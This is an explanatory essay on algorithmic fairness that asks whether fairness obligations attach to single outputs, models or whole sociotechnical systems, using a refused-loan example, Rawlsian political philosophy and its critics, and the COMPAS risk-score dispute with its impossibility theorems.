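# Should fairness obligations bind each AI output or the whole sociotechnical system?

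## The question and the terms it needs

Algorithmic fairness is the study of when it is fair to use computer models on people. Most of the work concerns models that help institutions hand out benefits and burdens such as loans, jobs, bail and welfare payments, though models that answer questions or make pictures raise the issue too. Researchers disagree about which test of fairness is right and, often without saying so, about what it should apply to. It could apply to each *output*, meaning what a model produces for one case, such as a score, label, ranking position or answer. It could apply to the whole model, or to the *decision*, meaning what a person or institution then does to someone, whether or not they rely on the output. Or it could apply to the entire *sociotechnical system*, which is the model together with the people, rules, data, incentives and appeal routes through which it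 affects anyone.

### One refused loan

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a bank whose past records happen to include several borrowers named Jamila, all of whom defaulted. The name has nothing to do with repaying loans, but a model built from those records may still use it to predict default. Suppose, with numbers added for illustration, that the model gives a new applicant named Jamila, who would in fact repay, a 30 percent chance of default. It gives an applicant with the same income, debts and history but a different name a 5 percent chance. The bank refuses anyone above 20 percent, so it refuses Jamila.

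The score looks unfair because of how the model reached it. The fact that she would have repaid is weaker evidence of unfairness than it seems, because if scores showing a 30 percent risk of default are generally accurate, seven in ten people who get one repay.

The complaint may not show up in the model's overall figures. Across ten thousand applicants, the model may predict well, with equal error rates for women and men and for every racial group, and a quirk that affects only a few applicants like Jamila will barely change those rates. A problem in the overall figures can also be absent from a single output. Speech-recognition systems make more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English, as *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out, but any one transcript may be perfect.

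The bank chose the 20 percent cut-off. If it had chosen 35 percent, Jamila would have got the loan with the same score. A cut-off determines how many good borrowers a lender will turn away to avoid a bad one, and a person can object to that choice without objecting to the model. The philosopher Robert Long, for instance, holds that where a mistake harms one group more than another, the threshold should differ between them.

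If loan officers may override the model, they can correct a bad recommendation, such as Jamila's, or reject a good one. The evidence on such overrides comes from bail decisions. Albright, whose study the encyclopedia entry cites, found that judges overrode score-based recommendations against cash bail more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Results can also be uneven when no individual judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, quotes research on Kentucky, where risk scores helped white defendants more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practice more than judges in racially mixed cities did.

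Suppose the officer follows the score and Jamila wants to complain, but there is nobody to complain to, or the person who answers cannot see why the score was high. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) describes due process as including access to the data and logic behind a decision and a chance to correct or challenge it. In US law, due process binds governments, so a private bank may owe less, though European data protection law has a similar idea. A bank with an accurate model and careful officers can still fail to provide these protections. Narayanan observes that they are expensive because they need staff, and saving on staff was a large part of the reason for automating.

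Jamila goes to another lender. If that lender uses the same model, or a rival product built from the same faulty records, it refuses her too, and so does the next. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman call this systemic exclusion. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) groups their term with two others for much the same thing, "outcome homogenization" and "algorithmic blackballing". On Creel and Hellman's account, an arbitrary refusal by one bank is not a moral concern in itself, provided the arbitrary feature is not a proxy for something like race. It becomes a concern when refusals across lenders together shut a person out of borrowing, which can happen without any single bank changing its conduct.

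The last thing that can be fair or unfair is the distribution of credit across society. Suppose every lender has fixed the Jamila problem and offers good appeals. Income and employment look like neutral criteria, but where some groups have much more trouble getting well-paid work, lenders who apply the criteria correctly will still lend less to those groups. A critic can call that pattern unfair without finding a mistake in any individual decision. A clerk could also mishandle Jamila's application in a country that distributes credit justly.

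People often misunderstand each other in this debate because they are judging fairness at different levels. Mulligan and colleagues attribute part of the confusion to the word "algorithm". Technologists usually mean a well-defined procedure inside a machine, while scholars in other fields often mean the procedure plus the people and institutions around it. Their case study is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. One can ask whether its scores are fair, whether the scores are fair as judges use them, or whether the resulting pattern of detention is fair. The ProPublica journalists who made COMPAS notorious mainly tested the scores.

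### Where the wrong lies, where it shows and who must act

People who ask whether something is unfair are usually asking three questions at once: where the wrong is located, where it can be measured, and who has a duty to address it. There is no reason to expect the same answer to all three.

Philosophers call the thing to which a principle of justice applies, whether an act, a model, an institution or a society, the *site* of justice. If Creel and Hellman are right, the wrong lies in Jamila's exclusion from borrowing altogether. No lender can measure that exclusion from its own files, which show only its own refusal, so someone would have to combine records from several lenders. The duty to act might fall on the vendor that sold the model, on a regulator, or on the lenders jointly.

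Measuring a disparity can also be easier than deciding who has to repair it. In 2016 Amazon used a data-driven system to choose which neighborhoods would get free same-day delivery. An investigation found that a Black resident's chance of living in a chosen neighborhood was less than half that of a white resident. Amazon said it chose the neighborhoods based on efficiency and cost. Narayanan thinks the result is unjust and suspects that residential segregation, income gaps and shopping patterns produced it. Much of the cause therefore lies in the country's history, and how much of that history one retailer has to repair remains an open question, which Narayanan would leave to democratic politics.

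On a related view, the model is a tool for finding a wrong that lies elsewhere. In the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Narayanan and two co-authors treat unequal error rates as a meaningful sign that a whole decision process may discriminate, but hold that nobody should treat equal rates as a constraint. Others locate the unfairness in the statistic itself. Brian Hedden, for example, argues that a model whose scores mean different things for different groups is unfair for that reason alone.

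Political philosophers disagree about whether there can be a wrong with no wrongdoer. Iris Marion Young argued that there can. She used the term *structural injustice* for cases where many people and institutions pursue their own goals, mostly within accepted rules, and the combined effect wrongs someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* gives two replies. One is that calling something an injustice means voicing a grievance, and a grievance requires a culpable agent, individual or collective. The other is that individuals may be liable for such outcomes even though they neither intended nor foresaw them. The dispute matters in practice for a lender in Jamila's case, because "we followed the rules" could be a full defense or a reason to ask who should change the rules.

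Duties can also differ in kind. Raman and colleagues, writing about general-purpose models that end up in uses their makers never planned, ask the companies that supply models to study how development choices affect fairness and to disclose whom they supply. They ask companies that build the models into products to test for harm in the model, the surrounding organization and society, because these companies are closer to the people affected. They decline to prescribe fair outcomes, so a company could fulfill all these duties to investigate and disclose while a wrong persisted.

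### Individual fairness, group fairness and a table of errors

*Individual fairness* is the requirement that people who are alike in the relevant respects be treated alike. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) turned it into a formal condition:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is how different two applicants are for the purpose of the loan, M(x) is the set of chances the model gives applicant x of each result, and D is the distance between two such sets. With both distances on a scale from 0 to 1, applicants who differ by 0.05 may have chances of approval that differ by at most five percentage points. Jamila and her financial twin differ by zero, so the condition requires treating them the same. The difficulty is in defining d, because the formula doesn't specify which differences count or how much, and somebody has to decide.

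*Group fairness* requires some statistic, such as an approval rate or an error rate, to be equal or nearly equal across groups. The simplest version is equal approval rates, which can coexist with obvious unfairness to individuals. Mulligan and colleagues describe a model that accepts 80 percent of men based on their characteristics, but assigns each woman a random number from one to ten and rejects her if it is nine or ten. The acceptance rate is 80 percent for both groups, even though the model ignores women's qualifications. Individual fairness does not always produce equal rates either: *Fairness Through Awareness* proves that its individual fairness condition guarantees them only if the two groups are already close in the traits that matter for the task.

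The other group measures come from counting errors. Suppose 1,000 people apply to Jamila's bank, the model gives each of them one of two scores, and the bank flags those with the higher score.

| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score 30 percent) | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not flagged (score 5 percent) | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that actually has the predicted trait, here 100 of 1,000 people, or 10 percent. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the trait whom the model flags, here 140 of 900, or about 16 percent. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the trait whom the model does not flag, here 40 of 100, or 40 percent. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the trait, here 60 of 200, or 30 percent.

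The choice of denominator greatly affects the result. The formulas above are the standard ones, and *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe, 2021) gives them in full. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on algorithmic fairness instead divides the number of people wrongly flagged by the total number flagged, which would give 140 of 200, or 70 percent, for the same bank. A real lender could not fill in the top row at all, because the people it refuses never get the chance to repay or default.

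*Calibration* means that scores match actual outcomes in every group, so that 30 percent of the people in each group who are given a 30 percent risk have the outcome. In the table, 60 of the 200 applicants given a 30 percent risk default, as do 40 of the 800 given a 5 percent risk, so the scores match the results for all applicants taken together. To establish calibration by sex, the bank would have to find the same match in separate tables for women and men. Lily Hu objects that an imperfect model calibrated for one pair of groups will fail for some other grouping. For example, it fails for people named Jamila if they get scores of 30 percent and nearly all of them repay. In addition, when base rates differ between groups, no imperfect model can equalize all of these measures at once.

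### Two terms from discrimination law

US law uses its own terms, which do not correspond exactly to the statistical ones. *Disparate treatment* is treating a person worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. For example, a lender may not base a credit decision on marital status, even if marital status correlates with repayment.

*Disparate impact* occurs when a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Basing credit decisions on ZIP codes can have this effect because some ethnic groups are concentrated in particular areas.

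The two can conflict. To even out results between groups, a lender may have to treat the groups differently, as with Long's separate thresholds, and could then be accused of disparate treatment.

In credit law, disparate impact is also called the "effects test", and its legal status is now in doubt. The test first appeared in 1977 in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule dropping the test in April 2026. Two organizations sued over the change on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

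### Worse than others, or less than was owed

Jamila could say, "You treated me worse than an applicant just like me." She could also say, "You owed me a reason and gave me none." The first claim is *comparative*, because checking it requires looking at how others fared. The second is *non-comparative*, because it would stand even if the bank had never had another customer. The philosopher Joel Feinberg drew this distinction. US constitutional law has a rough counterpart in its separate guarantees of equal protection and due process.

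The two kinds of claim call for different remedies. If the bank stops giving reasons to anyone, Jamila no longer has a comparative complaint about reasons, but her other complaint remains. Sometimes the two kinds of claim cannot both be met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on justice describes a case in which several candidates are equally deserving but there are too few honors for all of them. Honoring only some gives the rest a comparative complaint, while honoring none leaves every candidate with less than they deserve.

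Individual fairness and the group measures are both comparative. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) criticizes the whole field for this, because its measures cannot detect the wrong done to someone when a decision-maker ignores everyone's rights alike. Some philosophers reply that "fairness" means only the comparative notion and that the rest belongs under "justice". This dispute is partly about words, and an institution that owes someone a hearing owes it whether the obligation is called fairness or justice.

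Narayanan imagines that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS. One could still ask whether a state may jail people for crimes it predicts they will commit, which is a question about what it owes any defendant. One could also object to the whole arrangement, for instance because it delays deeper reform. This last kind of criticism does not fit neatly under either heading, and neither does John Rawls's theory of justice, which compares whole sets of social institutions.

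There are three broad positions on where fairness obligations fall. On the output view, anyone who issues or relies on an output owes the person it concerns a fair output, however good the outputs are on average. On the model view, those who build or choose a model must make sure its scores and errors meet a fairness standard across everyone it is used on. On the system view, the whole process, including staff and appeals, must affect people fairly, and a model's statistics are only evidence of whether it does.

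## Rawls and justice as a standard for institutions

The system view owes much to the political philosopher John Rawls. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999), first published in 1971, is mostly about the justice of society's *basic structure*, though Rawls grants that people also call laws, individual decisions and other people unjust. The basic structure is the way a society's main institutions, taken together, distribute rights and duties and divide the benefits of cooperation. It is far larger than one bank's lending process. Rawls's examples of these institutions include competitive markets, private ownership of the means of production, legal protection for freedom of thought, and the monogamous family.

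Rawls proposes two principles for the basic structure. The first, which takes priority, gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the protections of the rule of law. The second allows social and economic inequalities only on two conditions. People of similar ability must have roughly equal chances of reaching the better positions, which Rawls calls *fair equality of opportunity*. The inequalities must also benefit the worst-off members of society as much as possible, which is the *difference principle*. Rawls argues that people would choose these principles behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows what place in society they will occupy.

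### Why institutions come first

Rawls starts with the basic structure because its effects are "so profound and present from the start". Children begin life in different social positions, and the political and economic system strongly affects what each can expect. Nobody deserves their starting position, so merit cannot justify these inequalities. Schools, labor markets and property law had shaped Jamila's income and savings long before she applied to the bank that refused her because of her name.

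In his 1977 essay "The Basic Structure as Subject", Rawls also argued that the conditions that keep bargains fair, which he calls *background justice*, wear away over time unless institutions keep repairing them. Suppose two families each invest 100 honestly, one earning 6 percent a year and the other 3 percent. After fifty years one has about 1,840 and the other about 440, and their grandchildren compete for houses and school places from those positions. If enough families grow apart in wealth this way, some people can no longer afford to turn down a bad offer, and bargains stop being fair even though nobody cheated.

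Families and firms cannot do that repair themselves, because they cannot foresee how their choices will combine with millions of others. Rawls therefore leaves it to taxation, inheritance law and public education, while people and associations follow simpler rules, such as keeping promises and not defrauding anyone, and otherwise pursue their own aims. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* describes fair distribution in his theory as "a background matter". Individuals still have duties of justice, including a duty to support just institutions, but they need not run their lives by the difference principle. In a 1974 article Rawls called maximin, which means making the worst position as good as possible, "a macro not a micro principle". He did not intend it to govern how a doctor treats patients or how a university treats students.

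Philosophers sympathetic to Rawls disagree about how far his principles for institutions reach. David Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kevin Kordana would let the difference principle shape all of private law, including tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful injury. Freeman (2024), in *A Response to David Blankfein-Tabachnick & Kevin A. Kordana, on Rawlsian Contractualism*, argues that the principle applies to much of property and contract law but not to all of tort law. If Freeman is right, some of what people owe each other does not depend on what would most help the worst off.

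A Rawlsian can therefore deny that the difference principle applies to Jamila's score and still think the bank wronged her. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) criticizes researchers for borrowing principles for the basic structure, which leaves them without principles for individual actions, even though many of their worries concern such actions. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2026) goes further, suggesting on the basis of Rawls's focus on the basic structure that algorithmic fairness may be "an impossible union". Rawls's text does not support so strong a conclusion. He warns that his principles may not explain the fairness of voluntary arrangements and contracts, which implies that these can be fair or unfair by some other standard.

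### Cohen and Murphy against the division of labor

G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher at Oxford, attacked the restriction to institutions in "Where the Action Is" (1997). His target was the high pay that the difference principle seems to allow. A surgeon, for example, might perform extra operations for a salary of 300,000 but not for 150,000, although she could live well on the lower sum. Paying her more helps poor patients, so the inequality looks just. Cohen argues that the higher salary is necessary only because the surgeon insists on it. If she accepts the difference principle herself, she will have trouble explaining to her patients why she insists.

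A Rawlsian would naturally reply that the difference principle governs the tax system and leaves the surgeon's choice alone. Cohen first answered, in his Gifford Lectures, that Rawls also describes citizens of a just society as living in fraternity and fully realizing their nature as moral persons. That description fits badly with citizens who seek as much as they can get in the market. Cohen admitted that this was not decisive, since Rawls could still restrict the principle to institutions and drop the description. But Rawls would then have to give up some of the theory's attractive ideals.

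Cohen's main argument is a dilemma about which institutions belong to the basic structure. If the test is how deeply something affects people's lives, justice must cover personal choices as well as laws, because the way couples divide housework, employers' prejudices, and the salaries that skilled people hold out for all have deep effects. If only legally coercive institutions count, the restriction looks arbitrary. Rawls's reason for starting with the basic structure was its profound effects, and that reason gives no grounds for excluding equally powerful things that are not coercive. The restriction also fits poorly with Rawls's inclusion of the family, because habit and expectation hold a family's internal arrangements together at least as much as law does.

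Liam Murphy objected to the division of labor more generally in "Institutions and the Demands of Justice" (1998). Murphy calls Rawls's position dualism, because it has one set of fundamental principles for institutions and another for people. On Murphy's alternative, monism, the same fundamental principles apply to both, and institutions are tools for reaching goals that people already have reason to care about. The difference is clearest when institutions are unjust. For example, a rich person in an unjust country could either spend a year campaigning for tax reform, with little hope of success, or give money directly to people in poverty. Dualism seems to imply that this person's duty of justice is to campaign, which Murphy finds implausible if the money would do more good.

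Rawlsians have several answers, one of which appeals to disagreement about how to live. In the 1985 essay *Justice As Fairness*, Rawls wanted a public conception of justice that was as independent as possible of controversial philosophical and religious doctrines. People with very different ideals can obey the same tax law, but they may not be able to share an ethic that tells each of them how hard to work and for how much. Andrew Williams thinks principles of justice should apply to rules that people can see others following. Citizens can find out whether a tax rate is in force, but they can't easily tell whether a surgeon's salary demand is greedy or fair compensation for stressful work. Cohen replied that justice may require things nobody can verify.

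Cohen and Murphy challenge anyone who says that fairness is the system's responsibility and therefore not theirs. The bail judges who overrode risk scores more often for Black defendants were making choices, with large effects, inside a legal institution. Their arguments support duties for people who build, buy and follow models, but they do not show that each output must satisfy a principle of justice. A score is not a choice, and whether a prediction can be unjust apart from its use is a separate dispute. Williams's reply is also somewhat weaker here, because an auditor can run a model on thousands of cases to see what rule it follows, and nobody can examine a surgeon's conscience that way.

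### Gabriel's proposal for AI

Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, keeps Rawls's focus on the basic structure in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) but argues that AI is now part of it. Gabriel holds that major institutions are sociotechnical systems. Courts use risk scores for bail and parole, welfare agencies use models to decide who is eligible, and lenders and insurers use them to choose customers. The technology also changes the institutions that use it. Gabriel quotes the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who says of credit scores that labeling a customer a risk and pricing the loan accordingly makes the customer more likely to default.

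Gabriel then applies Rawls's two reasons for singling out the basic structure. AI systems have profound effects on people's lives because they help decide who gets healthcare or housing and whom the police visit. They also affect background justice because they turn a person's past choices into future opportunities, which can compound inequality.

Of the requirements that follow, public justification is the least familiar from the technical literature. Rawls thought citizens should be able to know and accept the grounds for the institutions that shape their lives. Gabriel takes this to mean that a private goal such as profit cannot by itself justify using AI in these settings, and that developers and users must also test the systems beforehand and explain their performance in nontechnical language. Jamila therefore has a claim to an explanation whether or not her score was accurate.

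AI must also respect basic liberties, and Gabriel thinks society may need to add privacy to the list. Equal liberty includes impartial administration of public rules, so a public agency whose model reproduces its officials' racial bias violates Rawls's first principle. Fair equality of opportunity requires more than removing bias at the moment of decision. It may require tools that actively counteract disadvantages of race, sex or class.

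The difference principle is the most demanding requirement. A system that makes the worst-off people worse off in absolute terms fails, however efficient it is. Even one that helps them a little may fail if another feasible design would have helped them more. Gabriel rejects the reply that companies can build what they like and governments can redistribute the proceeds afterwards, partly because a later payment does not repair damage to someone's self-respect. He acknowledges that the requirements may conflict, for example when consistent treatment of individuals produces different outcomes for different groups.

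Someone has to identify the alternative designs and predict their effects on the poorest people. A software vendor is badly placed to do either, but a legislature or regulator could at least compare ways of organizing welfare or credit as a whole. Gabriel gives no procedure for either task and presents the essay as a starting point.

### Whether a private firm's model belongs

A court's risk score is part of a coercive public institution, so it falls within the basic structure on almost any reading. A bank's credit model is harder to place. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* (Westerstrand, 2024) describes two accounts of the basic structure. On the coercive account, it includes only legally coercive institutions, which excludes private corporations. On the profound effects account, it includes a corporation that affects people's lives deeply enough. Westerstrand finds Rawls's own statements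 partly contradictory. Rawls stresses effects, but also says that his principles "may not work for the rules and practices of private associations".

Westerstrand includes every organization that provides or deploys AI, public or private, because these organizations have a profound impact, limit people's ability to act as free and equal persons, and play a key role in keeping background conditions just. These are good reasons to include a dominant credit-scoring company, but they hardly apply to a bakery that uses AI to plan its baking, so the conclusion is broader than the argument for it.

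Gabriel is more cautious. He includes lenders and insurers in the basic structure and is unsure about search engines and recommendation systems, which have profound effects but may not play the same part in background justice. He also argues that the boundary matters less than it seems. Rawls did not treat the media as part of the basic structure, yet held that a just society must organize them so that citizens keep fair political influence. By analogy, firms outside the basic structure must still avoid undermining just institutions, and Gabriel suggests that developers have "duties of deployment" to support those institutions.

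The law that governs lending is part of the basic structure, even if no lender is. So on the coercive account, the state must decide what lenders owe applicants, including reasons for refusals and limits on the data they use, and a lender's main duty of justice is to comply. This works tolerably well when the law is good. But when the law doesn't address an issue, or the government has just weakened it, the bank can say it has done all that justice requires, and Murphy's objection to dualism applies fully.

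### Rawls inside the model

Other researchers apply Rawls directly to a model without addressing the question of boundaries. *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* (2023) defends using his theory because automated decision-making is a "microcosm of social institutions", but acknowledges that the theory is about something larger.

Barsotti and Koçer (2022), two researchers at the Dutch bank ING, give the most explicit version in *MinMax fairness*. They compare computer science, which has many definitions of fairness and no compelling reason to choose among them, to political philosophy before Rawls. They argue that people behind a veil of ignorance would want to make the worst position as good as possible. In a model, the subgroup with the most errors is in the worst position, so the developer should minimize the largest subgroup error. To do this,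 the developer gives extra weight to the cases the model gets wrong and trains it to correct them. The method can also protect groups nobody listed in advance, such as people with an unrecorded disability.

Suppose one credit model is wrong about 10 percent of applicants in each of two groups, while another is wrong about 8 percent in one group and 4 percent in the other. Minimizing the highest error rate favors the second model, which makes fewer errors for both groups, but requiring equal error rates favors the first. Barsotti and Koçer's formal definition calls a model fair if it makes no more systematic errors for any subgroup than for the others. Read literally, this definition requires equal error rates, although their stated goal is to minimize the highest one.

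Critics doubt the connection with Rawls. Silva (2025), in *Justice and AI Fairness*, calls it "too big a jump" to go from principles for a constitution to constraints on a model's outputs. Silva also points out that Rawls defines the worst off as the people with the least income and wealth, whereas the AI fairness literature usually means groups defined by race or sex. The derivation of Rawls's difference principle also has a gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, Rawls later said that the maximin rule of choice cannot justify the principle on its own. The rule is not decisive against mixed proposals that already guarantee basic liberties, some equality of opportunity and a decent minimum income.

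Errors are also a poor measure of how well people's lives go. A credit model could be perfectly accurate about the poorest applicants and still refuse nearly all of them, leaving them as poor as before. In *Rawlsian AI fairness loopholes*, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) report that AI researchers and developers have widely adopted a definition that counts a technology as fair if it performs as well as possible for the least advantaged, and argue that this definition has loopholes. Minimizing the worst group's errors may still be sensible engineering, but it needs its own justification.

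Silva concludes that Rawls is the wrong guide to racist or sexist outputs. Rawls's theory for unjust societies aims to move them toward justice, so it could permit leaving a particular bias in place if removing it would set back that progress. Silva prefers Iris Marion Young's account of structural injustice. Silva's objection is fair when applied to Rawls's difference principle, but it gives too little weight to his first principle, under which applying a public rule in a biased way is already unjust.

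### Fair decisions that add up badly

Even if a model could apply the difference principle, applying it separately in each decision might hurt the worst off. Franke (2024) raises this problem in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*. A principle has the aggregation property if satisfying it in every decision guarantees satisfying it overall.

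For example, two decisions might affect the same two people, X and Y. Decision 1 can give each of them 3 units of benefit, or give X 2 and Y 9. Decision 2 can give each of them 3, or give X 9 and Y 2. In each decision, the equal option leaves the worse-off person with 3 rather than 2, so the difference principle, applied to each decision separately, selects the equal option both times.

| Decision 1 (X, Y) | Decision 2 (X, Y) | Totals (X, Y) | Worse-off person's total |
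|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (6, 6) | 6 |
| (2, 9) | (3, 3) | (5, 12) | 5 |
| (3, 3) | (9, 2) | (12, 5) | 5 |
| (2, 9) | (9, 2) | (11, 11) | 11 |

Choosing the equal option twice gives each person 6, while choosing the unequal option twice gives each 11. If two agencies make the decisions and only one switches to the unequal option (the middle rows), the worse-off person's total falls from 6 to 5. Neither agency can improve matters alone, so the duty to improve them must fall on both jointly or on someone with authority over both.

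The example depends on three assumptions. First, the same two people must face both decisions. If decision 2 concerned two strangers, X would be left with 2. Second, the losses must fall on different people. If both decisions offered (2, 9), choosing it twice would give X only 4, and the local rule would be right. Jamila's position is closer to this case when several lenders rely on the same faulty records. Third, the gains must be large enough. If each 9 were a 4, both routes would end at 6.

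The benefits must also be ones that can be added together. A cheap mortgage does not make up for a month of wrongful detention, and Rawls's priority of liberty rules out that trade. The result therefore proves only that local fairness does not guarantee fairness across the whole system. How often it fails to do so in practice is an empirical question.

Other theories of fairness share this problem. Strict equality avoids it, since equal shares plus equal shares make equal shares. But Paseau and Saunders (2015), in *Fairness and Aggregation*, prove that no non-trivial theory of fairness guarantees that separately fair distributions will be fair in total. They also note that two unfair distributions can combine into a fair one.

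*Towards Just AI Systems*, a forum post that builds on Franke's paper, uses an argument about repeated decisions to dispute a possible defense of local rules, that they usually work even if they sometimes fail. The post's own lotteries share the same worst outcome, which blurs the comparison, so the example here uses a different pair. One rule gives everyone 2 each time, and another gives each person an even chance of 1 or 5. Maximin selects the first rule because its worst outcome is 2 rather than 1. After ten decisions, the first rule has given everyone 20. Under the second, the average total is 30, and if the draws are independent, only about one person in eighteen ends up below 20.

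This argument depends mainly on the draws being independent. If the same applicants lose every time because every institution uses the same model, half the population ends with 10 and half with 50. Even when the draws are independent, roughly one person in a thousand ends with 10. Whether that matters depends on whether "the worst off" means the unluckiest individual or, as Rawls intended, a typical member of the least advantaged group.

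The post also considers a single government system that sets every household's taxes, benefits and insurance premiums. Such a system would look like part of the basic structure, and building the difference principle into it seems reasonable. But the post argues that jobs, housing and credit would still lie outside it, and that Rawls wanted people to judge major institutions together, "as one scheme". Gabriel's proposal has a similar problem because it judges each AI system by whether it does the most it can for the worst-off people within that system. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a published response to Franke, accepts that applying the principle locally is not enough and suggests that taxing billionaires or paying everyone a basic income may do more.

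## The COMPAS risk score and the fairness tests it cannot all pass

In Franke's example, several decisions were each fair on their own but bad in total. A single model can also pass one reasonable test of fairness and fail another on the same people. The standard example is COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, which ProPublica investigated in 2016. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), defended the tool, and researchers soon proved that no realistic risk score could have met both sides' standards of fairness.

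### What ProPublica counted

Broward County, Florida, uses COMPAS mainly to help judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Most people booked into the county jail answer a questionnaire, and the software turns their answers into a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 are labeled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's journalists obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial. They searched court records for later arrests, matching people by name and date of birth, and found errors in just under 4 percent of the 400 cases they checked. They counted a person as reoffending if police arrested them for a new offense within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

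To calculate the error rates, the journalists included only people they could follow for two full years and counted a medium or high score as a flag.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
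| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. Among people with a new arrest, it missed a much larger share of white defendants than Black defendants. The pattern held when medium scores were excluded and only high scores counted as flags, with false positive rates of 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants.

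Northpointe measured how many people with a given score reoffended. Among those flagged, the rates were similar for both groups, at 63 percent and 59 percent. The company called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups with different distributions of scores (quoted in Green 2021, *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*). Brian Hedden, who thinks calibration is the statistical test that matters, would side with Northpointe on this point. Northpointe also complained that one of ProPublica's accuracy tests included people with less than two years of follow-up. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the test's method takes time into account.

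COMPAS did worse on the kind of test Northpointe used when ProPublica compared women with men. Among defendants rated high risk, 47.5 percent of women and 61.2 percent of men reoffended within two years. A judge who read "high risk" the same way for everyone would have overestimated the danger from women. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. The county could have fixed this problem without settling the argument about race.

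### Why the false positive rates had to differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used ProPublica's data to confirm that COMPAS roughly passed Northpointe's test and failed ProPublica's. She then showed that, given the difference in base rates, a score that passed Northpointe's test had to fail ProPublica's.

Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them will reoffend. The tool flags a share (1 − FNR) of these people, where FNR is the false negative rate. The positive predictive value, PPV, fixes how many mistakes come with them. If PPV is 70 percent, for example, there are three wrongly flagged people for every seven correctly flagged, and in general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. The number of people wrongly flagged is therefore pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend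 gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, everything on the right is equal except p/(1 − p), so the false positive rates must differ. Here are two groups with base rates of 50 and 30 percent, a PPV of 70 percent and an FNR of 30 percent:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
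| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 = 12.9% |

The tool is equally good at finding reoffenders in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable. Yet a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool flags more people there and makes more mistakes. Those mistakes are also spread across fewer people, because group A has fewer people who will not reoffend.

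Equalizing one of these figures between the groups makes another unequal. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 12.9 percent with the same PPV, the tool could correctly flag only 150 of the group's 500 reoffenders and would miss the other 70 percent. If a better tool instead gave group A both of group B's error rates, its flags would be right about 84 percent of the time in group A and 70 percent in group B, and a judge would have a reason to treat a flagged person from group A more harshly. All three figures can be equal only if the tool never flags anyone wrongly, which was far from true of COMPAS. A PPV of 100 percent makes the false positive rate zero whatever the base rate.

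Base rates account for most of the gap in false positive rates in Broward County. If PPV and FNR had been equal for both groups, base rates of 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants would have made the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white rate. It was 1.9 times as high because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders, which outweighed the effect of Black defendants' slightly higher PPV. Northpointe was therefore right that some gap was unavoidable, but the size of the gap also depended on the cut-off, which people choose.

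### The general theorem

Chouldechova's formula covers a tool that either flags a person or does not. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: every score matches the actual share of outcomes in each group.
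- Balance for the negative class: people without the trait have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the trait have the same average score in both groups.

A scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

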